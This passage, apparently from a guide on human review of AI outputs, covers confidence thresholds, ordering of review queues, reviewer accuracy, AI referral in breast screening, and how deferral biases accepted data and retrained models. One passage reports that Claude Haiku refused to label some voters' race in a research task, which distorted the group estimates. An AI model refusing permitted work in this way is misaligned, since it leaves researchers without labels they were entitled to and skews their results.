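For the retailer's staff, this is 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2%. Only 1.9% of the 642 messages that pass at τ = 0.90 are wrong, so reviewing them too would add slightly more errors than it removed. Reviewing everything therefore leaves 28.0 errors, compared with 26.2 under the combined rule.

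This limit ignores the cost of staff time. When that cost is included, at the earlier prices of $2 per review and $100 per error, the limit is 2% for perfect reviewers and about 4.3% for these reviewers.

### A long queue and a short one

Two systems from 2026 differed in the share of outputs they sent to review and the share of errors they caught. *RobustDefect-LLM*, the defect classifier with a threshold of 0.90, sent 87.8% of its test images to people and caught both of its errors. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) flagged 17.6% to 22.9% of judgments on three tasks and caught 71.1% to 87.7% of the errors.

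VERDI scores the confidence of a language model that checks statements against source documents. At the job site Indeed, for example, the model checks whether an AI-written claim about a vacancy matches the advertisement. VERDI measures three things in the reasoning the model has already written: how many steps support the final verdict, how one-sided the findings on individual claims are, and whether the quotations occur in the source. A small statistical model turns these measurements into a confidence score.

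The table compares the defect classifier with VERDI's check of job details, using counts worked out from the published percentages. The last row assumes reviewers like the retailer's:

| | Defect classifier | VERDI, job details |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 270 | 473 |
| Wrong before review | 2 | 77 |
| Sent to review | 237 | 108 |
| Errors caught | 2 | 68 |
| Reviews per error caught | 118.5 | 1.6 |
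| Errors left after review | 4.9 | 17 |

Such reviewers would leave the defect system with more errors than it would have without review, because they would change 4.7 correct labels to incorrect ones while looking for two that were already wrong.

Much of the difference comes from how common the errors are. Even a perfect filter would have to flag 16% of the judgments about job details, but only 0.7% of the defect images.

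The rest comes mainly from where the developers set the threshold. Qi and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the share of errors flagged minus the share of correct judgments flagged. The defect classifier's developers fixed theirs at 0.90 in advance, without a systematic search, and the classifier was underconfident. Its confidence averaged 79.9% on the 223 images that scored between 0.60 and 0.90, but it classified all of them correctly.

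The defect classifier's confidence scores separated errors from correct results well. Both errors were among the 14 images with the lowest scores, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.955, compared with 0.879 for VERDI on job details. But two errors are too few for a precise estimate, and a factory's pictures may be worse than the test images. When the developers added mild blur, noise and changes in brightness, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 87.8%, or about 33 errors in 270 images. A strict threshold would waste less of the reviewers' time under those conditions.

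The strict threshold also accepted too few outputs to estimate their accuracy precisely. All 33 were correct, but the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy goes down to 89.4%.

### When the number of reviews is fixed

A team that can do only so many reviews a day can set τ to fit that limit. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 messages, staff can read 2,000, and the two systems disagree on 1,200. That leaves 800 reviews for messages on which the systems agree. The retailer sorts those messages by confidence and sends the 800 lowest to review. If the next-lowest confidence is 0.87, then τ is 0.87.

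If the systems disagree on more than 2,000 messages, no threshold will fit the budget. The retailer must then accept some disagreements, let messages wait, or find more staff. If many labels tie at the cut-off, the retailer has to choose among them at random or by another signal.

A threshold set this way also changes with the workload. On a day with 15,000 messages and 1,800 disagreements, only 200 reviews remain for outputs the classifier agrees with only at low confidence, so τ falls and more errors get through without review. To keep an error guarantee, the retailer must hold τ fixed and let the review queue grow.

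Medical researchers have also set cut-offs based on workload. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which researchers chose a cut-off for the AI score in advance to exclude about half of the examinations from human reading.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) instead looked for the most accurate combination of model and people within a limit on deferrals. Their model estimated the chance that a wildlife photograph contained an animal, and people received the photographs whose estimates fell between two cut-offs. They tested many pairs of cut-offs on photographs that people had already labelled and chose a deferral rate of about 1%.

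The researchers estimated that this would leave people about 1,000 pictures a month instead of 109,000, and at most 3 hours of work instead of 302. The model was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so the review queue contained many errors. An experiment described below tested whether people could correct them.

### Which outputs to review first

When staff can't finish the queue, they should start with the messages where the classifier confidently disagrees with the AI. In the harder inbox, they would find 20 errors by reading those 30 messages, compared with about seven by reading 30 picked at random from the 358 deferred messages.

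By the earlier rough counts, about 13 of 19 confident disagreements in the support-chat study were errors, compared with 10 of 41 hesitant agreements. A queue sorted only by the verifier's confidence, lowest first, would put the confident disagreements last.

Confidence also helps to rank the disagreements. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for labelling mistakes in existing datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. They averaged the probabilities from four language models, each with four prompts, and compared the results with the labels of 640 examples. Two of the researchers then judged the disagreements without seeing the dataset's label or the models' label.

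The models disagreed with about 182 labels, of which about 84 (46%) were wrong. When the models disagreed with more than 95% confidence, more than two-thirds of the labels were wrong. Nahum and colleagues counted a label as right whenever the models agreed with it, so their figures leave out any errors that the labels and models shared.

Disagreement is less useful in tasks with many acceptable answers, such as translation, than in labeling, where two correct answers must match. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026), three models translated 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of an early collection of Buddhist scriptures. Reviewing the 20% of translations that differed most from the other models' versions would catch an estimated 40.9% of major errors, about twice as many as reviewing a random 20%.

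Scores from a panel of stronger models worked much better. In a sample of 3,000 translations, the riskiest 10% by these scores contained 81.6% of the major errors. The sample deliberately included many risky translations, so the 81.6% isn't directly comparable with the 40.9%. The same three models also labelled the errors, although they had a human translation for reference when doing so. On 500 translations that Metzger labelled by hand, the panel's scores still predicted errors best.

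### The riskiest output may not be the best one to review

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that a queue should also take account of what a review can achieve. They score each answer by

review value = r × c × h ÷ q

where r is the risk that the answer is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer could correct it, h is the harm it would do, and q is the cost of the review.

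Suppose one answer has a 90% risk of overstating what a study covered, and another has a 60% risk of containing a wrong number. Park and colleagues set c at 0.09 for the first kind of error, because the source may not show how to fix it, and at 1 for the second, because the right number is in the source. They set h at 2 for the first and 1 for the second. If both reviews cost the same, the values are 0.16 for the first answer and 0.60 for the second, so the reviewer should check the number first.

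They tested this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144:

| Order of review | Errors left unreviewed | Errors left after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| By risk | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| By review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |

There were 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews, so at least 60% of the errors had to go unreviewed. Both informed queues came close to this limit, but the review-value queue led to about 102 repairs, compared with 43 for the risk queue.

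The gain meant leaving some serious errors unreviewed. In one run, the review-value queue included nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the answers that overstated a study's scope. When Park and colleagues weighted the unreviewed errors by harm, the review-value queue did worse than the risk queue. They also inserted the errors themselves and used fixed rules to decide which ones were repairable. A reviewer would get no credit for withholding a misleading answer they couldn't correct.

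In a sorting task like the retailer's, ease of correction varies less, because staff can usually pick the right desk once they have read the message, but the harm from a mistake can vary widely. Preventing a 40% chance of a mistake that costs $5 is worth $2, while preventing a 10% chance of misfiling a safety complaint, a mistake that would cost $500, is worth $50.

### Reviewers get the harder cases

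The example assumed that staff make mistakes at the same rates on every message, but messages that confuse a classifier may also confuse people. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center found that radiologists made more mistakes on examinations where the AI was less certain.

Bondi and colleagues measured this effect on their deferred wildlife photographs. They asked 198 people recruited online to judge 80 of the photographs, chosen so that the model was right on half. When people didn't see the model's label, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

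These rates imply that review would have raised accuracy on all the deferred pictures only from 57.7% to about 60%. Reviewers would correct about half of the model's mistakes but change a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Earlier volunteers had been right on about 96% of ordinary pictures, so a company that measures its reviewers on ordinary items may badly overestimate how well they will do on deferred ones.

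### What the reviewer sees

The same experiment varied what people knew about the model. The two figures for visible labels are estimates from the published averages:

| | Model's label hidden | Model's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the model had deferred | 58.4% right | about 56% right |
| Told that the model had deferred | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that knowing about the deferral led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder.

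Without a deferral notice, showing the label raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. At those rates, showing the label raises average accuracy only if the model is right on more than 63% of the deferred items. In the harder inbox, the producer was right on 56% of the messages where the verifier disagreed, so showing its label there would lower average accuracy.

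A deferral notice can have side effects, though. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in an online survey. Each patient had acute respiratory failure, which could have up to three causes, each with its own treatment. An AI system either showed a prediction for every cause or withheld those likely to mislead and displayed a message that it "defers to you". About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. For the causes with such predictions, the results were:

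| | Treatment decisions that were right | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Misleading predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions returned unneeded treatments to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They could also still see the AI's predictions for the other causes, which may have drawn their attention away from the missing one. By contrast, the wildlife experiment had only one question per picture.

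The rise in untreated conditions was 13 percentage points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues didn't design the study to compare these groups, so experience may not be the reason for the difference.

The safest arrangement for the retailer is probably to show staff the message without either system's label and let them choose a category. The software can then compare their choice with the producer's label.

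### Long queues and rare errors

A stricter threshold sends more outputs to reviewers, but a smaller share of them are wrong. In the harder inbox, 44% of the labels that staff review are wrong when only agreement is required, 25% at τ = 0.90 and 13% at τ = 0.99. In the defect classifier's queue, 0.8% were wrong. A reviewer who has just approved 100 correct labels in a row may check the next one less carefully.

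Nahum and colleagues list fatigue and inattention among the reasons even experts mislabel data. If the longer queue at τ = 0.99 caused the retailer's staff to overlook 20% of wrong labels instead of 10%, the total number of errors left would rise from 30.1 to 39.2, slightly more than if outputs were accepted on agreement alone.

The retailer can estimate how often staff overlook wrong labels by adding messages with known categories to the normal queue, some labelled correctly and some incorrectly. It needs a fair number of incorrect labels to get a precise estimate. If staff overlook 10 of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

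### Referral in breast screening

The largest tests of this division of work are in breast screening. In *decision referral*, an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to radiologists. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this with past examinations from Germany. They counted examinations with very low AI scores as normal and those with very high scores as suspicious, and used the radiologist's original decision for the rest.

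At two screening sites that had not supplied training data, the results for different pairs of thresholds included:

| | Rightly cleared by AI | Cancers found (sensitivity) | Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Referral, loosest threshold for clearing | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Referral, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
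| Referral, strictest threshold for clearing | 44.5% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| AI alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall, but it improved the combined result because it was better on the cases it was confident about. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so the sensitivities don't count cancers that both original readers missed.

The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach in practice with 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists still read every examination. The software tagged some as normal and displayed an alert if a radiologist was about to clear one it had classified as highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted only 1,077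 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about an eighth of all those in the AI group.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled about the same share of women for further tests in both groups. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the adjustment may not have removed every difference.

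The normal tags may also have influenced the readers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Among examinations that the AI classified as normal, they found 13 cancers per 100,000 when at least one reader used the AI software and 23 when neither did. They may have trusted the tag too much, but the difference is based on only 45 cancers, the groups weren't randomly assigned, and the AI group recalled slightly more of these women, not fewer.

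In the AI group, reading the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. As with the retailer's most confident messages, human review produced many more false alarms than corrections. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher, and the recall rate 15.0% lower, than without AI.

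ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a randomised trial in Sweden in which radiologists read every examination, with one reader for low-risk cases and two for high-risk cases. Earlier analyses had found 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

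The full results also covered interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include some that the readers missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Among the trial's 105,934 women, the rate in the AI group was no worse than in the group without AI, within a margin set for the comparison.

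In a simulation with Dutch examinations, Verboom's team let the AI recall women as well as clear them. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that the AI's certainty was high enough for it to decide 38% of cases. Its AUROC was 0.96 on those cases and 0.87 on the rest. Cancer detection was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalls were almost unchanged. If the strategy were used in practice, 19% of the recalled women would be called back without a radiologist having looked at their images.

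AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, in which Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk examinations by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the Institut national du cancer, France's national cancer agency.

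OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the two strategies together found 252 cancers, 54 of them only with the AI strategy and 24 only with standard reading. The AI strategy therefore found 228 cancers and standard reading found 198. Of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, the AI had cleared 11 without review, and the other 13 had gone to radiologists, who overlooked them.

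## Whom and what does the accepted set leave out?

Accepted outputs aren't a random sample of what came in. The combined rule favours common categories, clear cases and groups that the verifier knows well, because that is where two systems most easily agree with high confidence. Suppose technical faults make up 10% of the retailer's messages. Customers describe faults in many different ways, so the rule accepts only 30% of these messages, compared with 70% of the rest:

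| | Incoming | Accepted | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical faults | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 6,300 | 2,700 |
| Faults as a share of the total | 10% | 4.5% | 20.6% |

In general,

share of accepted set = share of all items × category's coverage ÷ overall coverage

which is 10% × 30% ÷ 66% = 4.5% here. Low coverage doesn't distort the mix by itself. If the rule accepted 30% of every category, faults would still be 10% of the accepted set.

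A model that selects which items to label can have the same effect on groups of people. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names, and compared its answers with the race the voters had stated at registration. Haiku labelled only half of the voters, and was right on 89.3% of those. It gave no usable label for 75% of Black voters, 68% of White voters, 29% of Asian voters and 18% of Hispanic voters.

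Black voters made up 28% of these four groups, but at those rates they made up only about 14% of the voters Haiku labelled. Mislabelling lowered their share further. In the full sample, which also included other groups, Haiku's labels implied a Black share of 9.7%, when the true share was 25%. Haiku left some voters unlabelled because it refused to answer, not because their names were difficult, so a model's safety training can also affect whom it leaves out.

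Unusual wording can have a similar effect. Soria (2026), in *High Agreement, Different Stories*, compared eight language models with human coders on 3,200 survey responses. The models agreed less with the humans on responses from some demographic groups, partly because those responses differed in length, clarity and typicality. A verifier is likely to give the same responses lower confidence scores.

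### How a threshold can widen accuracy gaps

Raising the confidence threshold can improve average accuracy while widening the gap between groups. Jones and colleagues tested this on five collections of photographs, X-rays and texts, each with a misleading clue that usually goes with the right answer. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often drain this fluid with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube instead. It then misses fluid in patients without a tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

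Average accuracy rose with the threshold in all five collections, but the accuracy of the lowest-accuracy group fell in the hair-colour photographs mentioned earlier. In three other collections, including the X-rays, that group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In the fifth, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose slowly. Deferring half of all items there raised it from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

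The explanation lies in each group's margins (confidence scores, with a minus sign for wrong labels). A threshold defers the items with margins near zero. Suppose two groups of 1,000 messages have margins that follow bell curves of the same width. Measured in standard deviations, the average margin is 1 in group A and 0.3 in group B, and the rule defers every message with a margin between −1 and 1:

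| | A, no threshold | A, with threshold | B, no threshold | B, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 841 | 500 | 618 | 242 |
| Wrong | 159 | 23 | 382 | 97 |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 95.6% | 61.8% | 71.4% |

The threshold removes 86% of group A's errors but only 75% of group B's, because more of group B's errors have high confidence. It also defers 61% of group B's correct labels, compared with 41% of group A's.

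Jones and colleagues compared each threshold with an imaginary rule that accepts the same number of right and wrong labels but picks them without regard to group. In this example, that rule would give group B 79% accuracy. In the real data, the worst groups also had substantially lower accuracy under the thresholds than under the imaginary rule. They proved that a threshold can never give the worse group higher accuracy than the imaginary rule if the two curves belong to a broad family that includes the bell curve and differ only in position.

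As a remedy, they also tried training the classifier to minimise its error on whichever group it handles worst. This made the groups' accuracies much more similar before any deferral, and raising the threshold then helped every group at a comparable rate. However, the developer has to know which group each training example belongs to.

Later work changes the rule for deferring instead. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts income. When it rejected only uncertain predictions, the rate at which it wrongly predicted a low income differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups, with white men and Black women at the extremes. When it also rejected predictions at high risk of being unfair, the largest difference fell to 20 points, but overall performance improved slightly less. *Classification with abstention but without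 disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a method that adjusts the output of any classifier that gives scores. It uses unlabelled examples to meet limits on both the disparity between groups and the deferral rate.

### Unequal error and unequal deferral

A group can be worse off because more of its accepted labels are wrong or because more of its items have to wait for a person. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. Suppose the verifier has seen few messages from customers who write in a second language. The retailer receives 1,000 messages from them and 1,000 from native speakers, and considers three policies:

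| Policy | Native speakers accepted | Error | Second-language writers accepted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 800 | 1% | 400 | 4% |
| Equal deferral | 800 | 1% | 800 | 8% |
| Equal error | 800 | 1% | 100 | 1% |

Accepting more messages from the second group lets in labels with lower confidence, while a stricter threshold for that group makes more of its customers wait. The retailer could also equalise both figures by treating native speakers worse, but that would help nobody. The solution is a verifier that separates right labels from wrong ones equally well in both groups.

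Whether deferral is a burden depends on what happens next. The person affected may wait an extra day for a refund, or an experienced member of staff may look at their case.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses a method that lists the plausible answers for each person and defers if both "yes" and "no" remain. The list was meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and on average it did, but the rate was 99% for adults under 40 and 82% for those aged 60 or over. The method deferred 3.5% of the younger group and 58.6% of the older group, and it was wrong in 44% of the older cases it did decide.

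Calibrating each group separately raised the older group's success rate to 90%, but also raised its deferral rate to 71.2%. A deferred case always counts as a success because its list contains both answers, so the 10% of failures all came from the 28.8% of people for whom the method made a decision. About a third of those decisions must therefore have been wrong.

The choice of confidence score also affects who gets deferred. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, proved that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group. They tested three image models on pictures of land birds and waterbirds, some against the wrong kind of background. Their first score was the gap between the model's two highest raw scores, which ranks pictures in the same order as softmax confidence when there are two categories. Coverage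 in the least-accepted group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average with a threshold meant to accept 80% of the pictures.

Using only the highest raw score reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the accepted-set error by about 2 points. On a second collection, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change did little to improve coverage for one of the three models and raised the error in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points for all three. Sahoo and colleagues point out that adding random noise to a score evens out coverage simply by making the score less informative. A fairer score should therefore do better than noise, but the highest raw score didn't for one model on the second collection.

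Deferral can even make the accepted decisions look fair. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, used scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among the cases the system decided, they equalised four measures of error between Black and white defendants in three ways: by deferring only white defendants, only Black defendants, or the same share of each. All three methods equalise the measures, but they differ greatly in how they treat the two groups. The results across all defendants also depend on whoever decides the deferred cases.

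Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, detected no disparity between writing styles when the decision model Jev referred the 20% of cases it was least certain about. Language models had rewritten complaints about financial companies in 36 styles associated with age, education, social status and place. Priest cautions that the result doesn't show there is no disparity. The rewrites were also meant to keep the facts the same, but real groups may differ in what they complain about as well as how they write.

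### Statistics computed from accepted outputs

A manager who planned next year's staffing from the accepted messages would expect 4.5% of messages to be about technical faults and hire fewer than half the technicians needed. Missing labels can also distort comparisons between groups. In the voter study, White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the difference was 10.3 years when calculated from Haiku's labels. Pipal and colleagues traced 4.4 of the 6 extra years to missing labels. Haiku was especially likely to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger on average than Black voters overall. Giving Black voters more weight wouldn't correct this, because the ones left out tend to be older than the ones kept.

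*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns about measuring fairness only among accepted people. A system trained to reduce the measured difference between groups can learn to accept similar people from each group while a large difference remains in the whole population.

The standard correction uses the machine's labels for every item, accepted or not, and a random sample that people have also labelled:

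corrected estimate = machine's average over all items + average of (human − machine) in the sample

Suppose the producer labels 7% of all 10,000 messages as technical faults. Staff label a random 500 without seeing the producer's labels. In this sample, the producer misses 18 faults and wrongly labels 3 other messages as faults, so its count is 15 too low, or 3% of the sample. The corrected estimate is 7% + 3% = 10%.

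The sample alone would also give an unbiased estimate, but a less precise one. If staff found 51 faults in the 500 messages, the estimate would be 10.2%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points. The corrected estimate has a margin of about 1.8 points, because its only uncertainty comes from the messages on which the producer and staff differ. The retailer would need about 1,100 human labels to get the same precision from labels alone.

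As in the audits described earlier, people can check some items more often than others. If π is an item's chance of being checked, the correction divides the difference (human − machine) by π, so a checked item with a 5% chance counts 20 times. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that one such method, design-based supervised learning, remains valid however biased the machine's labels are. It requires only that each item's chance of being checked is known and not too close to zero.

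Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, used this freedom to check more of the texts that a language model was likely to get wrong, judging by its stated confidence. They estimated quantities such as how hedging affects the perceived politeness of a request. Their method needed over 25% fewer human labels than the alternatives in each of three areas of research. Treating the model's labels as human labels could give very inaccurate estimates, with confidence intervals that often missed the true value.

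The correction is more precise with probabilities than with labels alone. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category for news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, after a direct correction, estimates based on the full probabilities had less error than those based only on the top label, by 3% to 21%.

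Correction can also make estimates less accurate, because a small human sample adds random error. On the protest reports, the uncorrected estimates were closer to the truth than the corrected ones for all three models. On the news sentences, however, Qwen's uncorrected estimates were further from the truth than its corrected ones. A researcher can't know in advance which case applies, but correction protects against the worse case.

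### Training on accepted outputs

A company may also want to train its next model on accepted outputs. These are plentiful and mostly right, but they contain too few examples of some categories and too few hard cases within each category. They also contain the errors the classifier missed.

A shortage of one category among accepted messages can grow with retraining. Suppose the retailer trains a new verifier only on accepted messages, in which faults make up 4.5% instead of 10%. A classifier learns how common each category is as well as what it looks like. If the accepted faults are otherwise typical, the new verifier's odds that a message is about a fault will be 3/7 of what they were, which is the ratio of the two coverages, 30% to 70%. A fault that used to receive a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, will now have odds of 3.9 to 1, or a probability of 0.79. With a threshold of 0.90,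 that message now goes to a person, so the next training set will contain even fewer faults.

Researchers have studied this most in *self-training*, where a model learns from its own confident labels. Seedat, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *You can't handle the (dirty) truth*, describe the usual loop:

1. Train a model on a small set of human-labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large unlabelled set.
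3. Add the labels that pass a test, usually of confidence, to the training set.
4. Train again and repeat.

Existing methods usually don't revise a label after adding it, even though later models should be better than the one that produced it. Mistakes in the original human labels also spread, because the first model learns from them. Seedat and colleagues address this by reconsidering every example in each round, including the human-labelled ones.

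Even accurate labels may do little to improve a model trained on them. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), a model labelled photographs of clouds and kept the labels with a confidence of at least 0.95. The photographs selected this way tended to show easy, distinctive skies rather than ambiguous scenes with several kinds of cloud. The paper concludes that the main problem was the lack of new information in these photographs, rather than wrong labels.

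Common categories also tend to get higher confidence. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) applied self-training to politicians' tweets. After one round, confidence averaged 0.94 for tweets about problems, the largest category, and 0.87 for another category, so a single threshold of 0.90 would favour tweets about problems. The paper suggests a lower threshold for the smaller category, or a limit on how many examples each category can add to the training data.

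Separate thresholds for each category can work well. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026) lowers the threshold for categories that the model has learned poorly and raises it for those it predicts too often. In pixel-by-pixel image labeling, the model found 86.4% of the pixels in rare categories when the thresholds accounted for both factors, compared with about 77% when they accounted for only one. Precision also rose, so the gain didn't come just from guessing rare categories more often. Snapshot Safari's separate rules for rare species served a similar purpose.

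The same divide can appear between groups of people or types of text. *The Rich Get Richer* (2021) studied a broad family of methods that learn from unlabelled data. It found that groups the model already handled well gained the most, while those it handled badly could end up worse off.

Training on wrong labels can also reinforce the errors. In Khanbayov and Kurban's study, a model became less accurate after training on its own most common answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on hard questions. To address this, it gives more weight to answers that an outside tool has verified.

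### When the deferred items come back

Deferred items aren't lost, because people label them. If the retailer puts the 3,400 reviewed messages back with the 6,600 accepted ones, technical faults again make up 10% of the total. This also restores the hard cases, whose human labels make them some of the most useful examples for training.

This removes the selection bias but leaves the missed errors. Suppose 60 of the 300 accepted faults have the wrong label, and 10 accepted messages that are not faults have the label "technical fault". Even if reviewers make no mistakes, the merged records show 950 faults instead of 1,000. *Large Language Model Hacking* gives the same warning about using human labels for some items and a language model's labels for the rest.

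Pipal and colleagues measured the two kinds of bias separately when they filled Haiku's gaps with labels from pyethnicity, a program trained on voter records. This almost eliminated the error in the age gap, which had come mostly from missing labels. It didn't help with party registration. The true gap was 53 points, with 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters registered as Democrats, but Haiku's labels alone gave a gap of 34 points and the filled-in set gave 27. Wrong labels make the two groups look more alike because they mix them together. Good human reviewers filling the same gaps would have added fewer wrong labels than pyethnicity did, but they couldn't have corrected the ones Haiku had already given.

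A random audit of accepted messages can correct the remaining bias. Staff already check every deferred message, so if they also check a random 5% of the accepted ones, every message has a known, nonzero chance of being checked. In this example, one day's audit would estimate the shortfall at 50 faults on average, with a margin of error of about 70, which is too imprecise to be much use. Over 20 days, the estimate would be about 1,000, with a margin of about 320, so the retailer could detect the shortfall and correct for it.

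The repair fails entirely if the deferred items never return to the dataset. Researchers may drop the cases a model declined to label. Filters for generated training data discard rejected examples, and *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class or group might disappear from a filtered dataset. At the retailer, staff might forward a deferred message to the right desk without recording its category, so the customer gets an answer but the records contain only accepted labels.

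If staff can label only part of the queue for the records, they should choose that part at random. A random sample of 340 of the 3,400 deferred messages would contain about 70 faults, and counting each sampled message ten times would represent the whole queue without bias. The 340 messages that are quickest to label would probably be the clearest ones, so the records would again leave out the hard cases.
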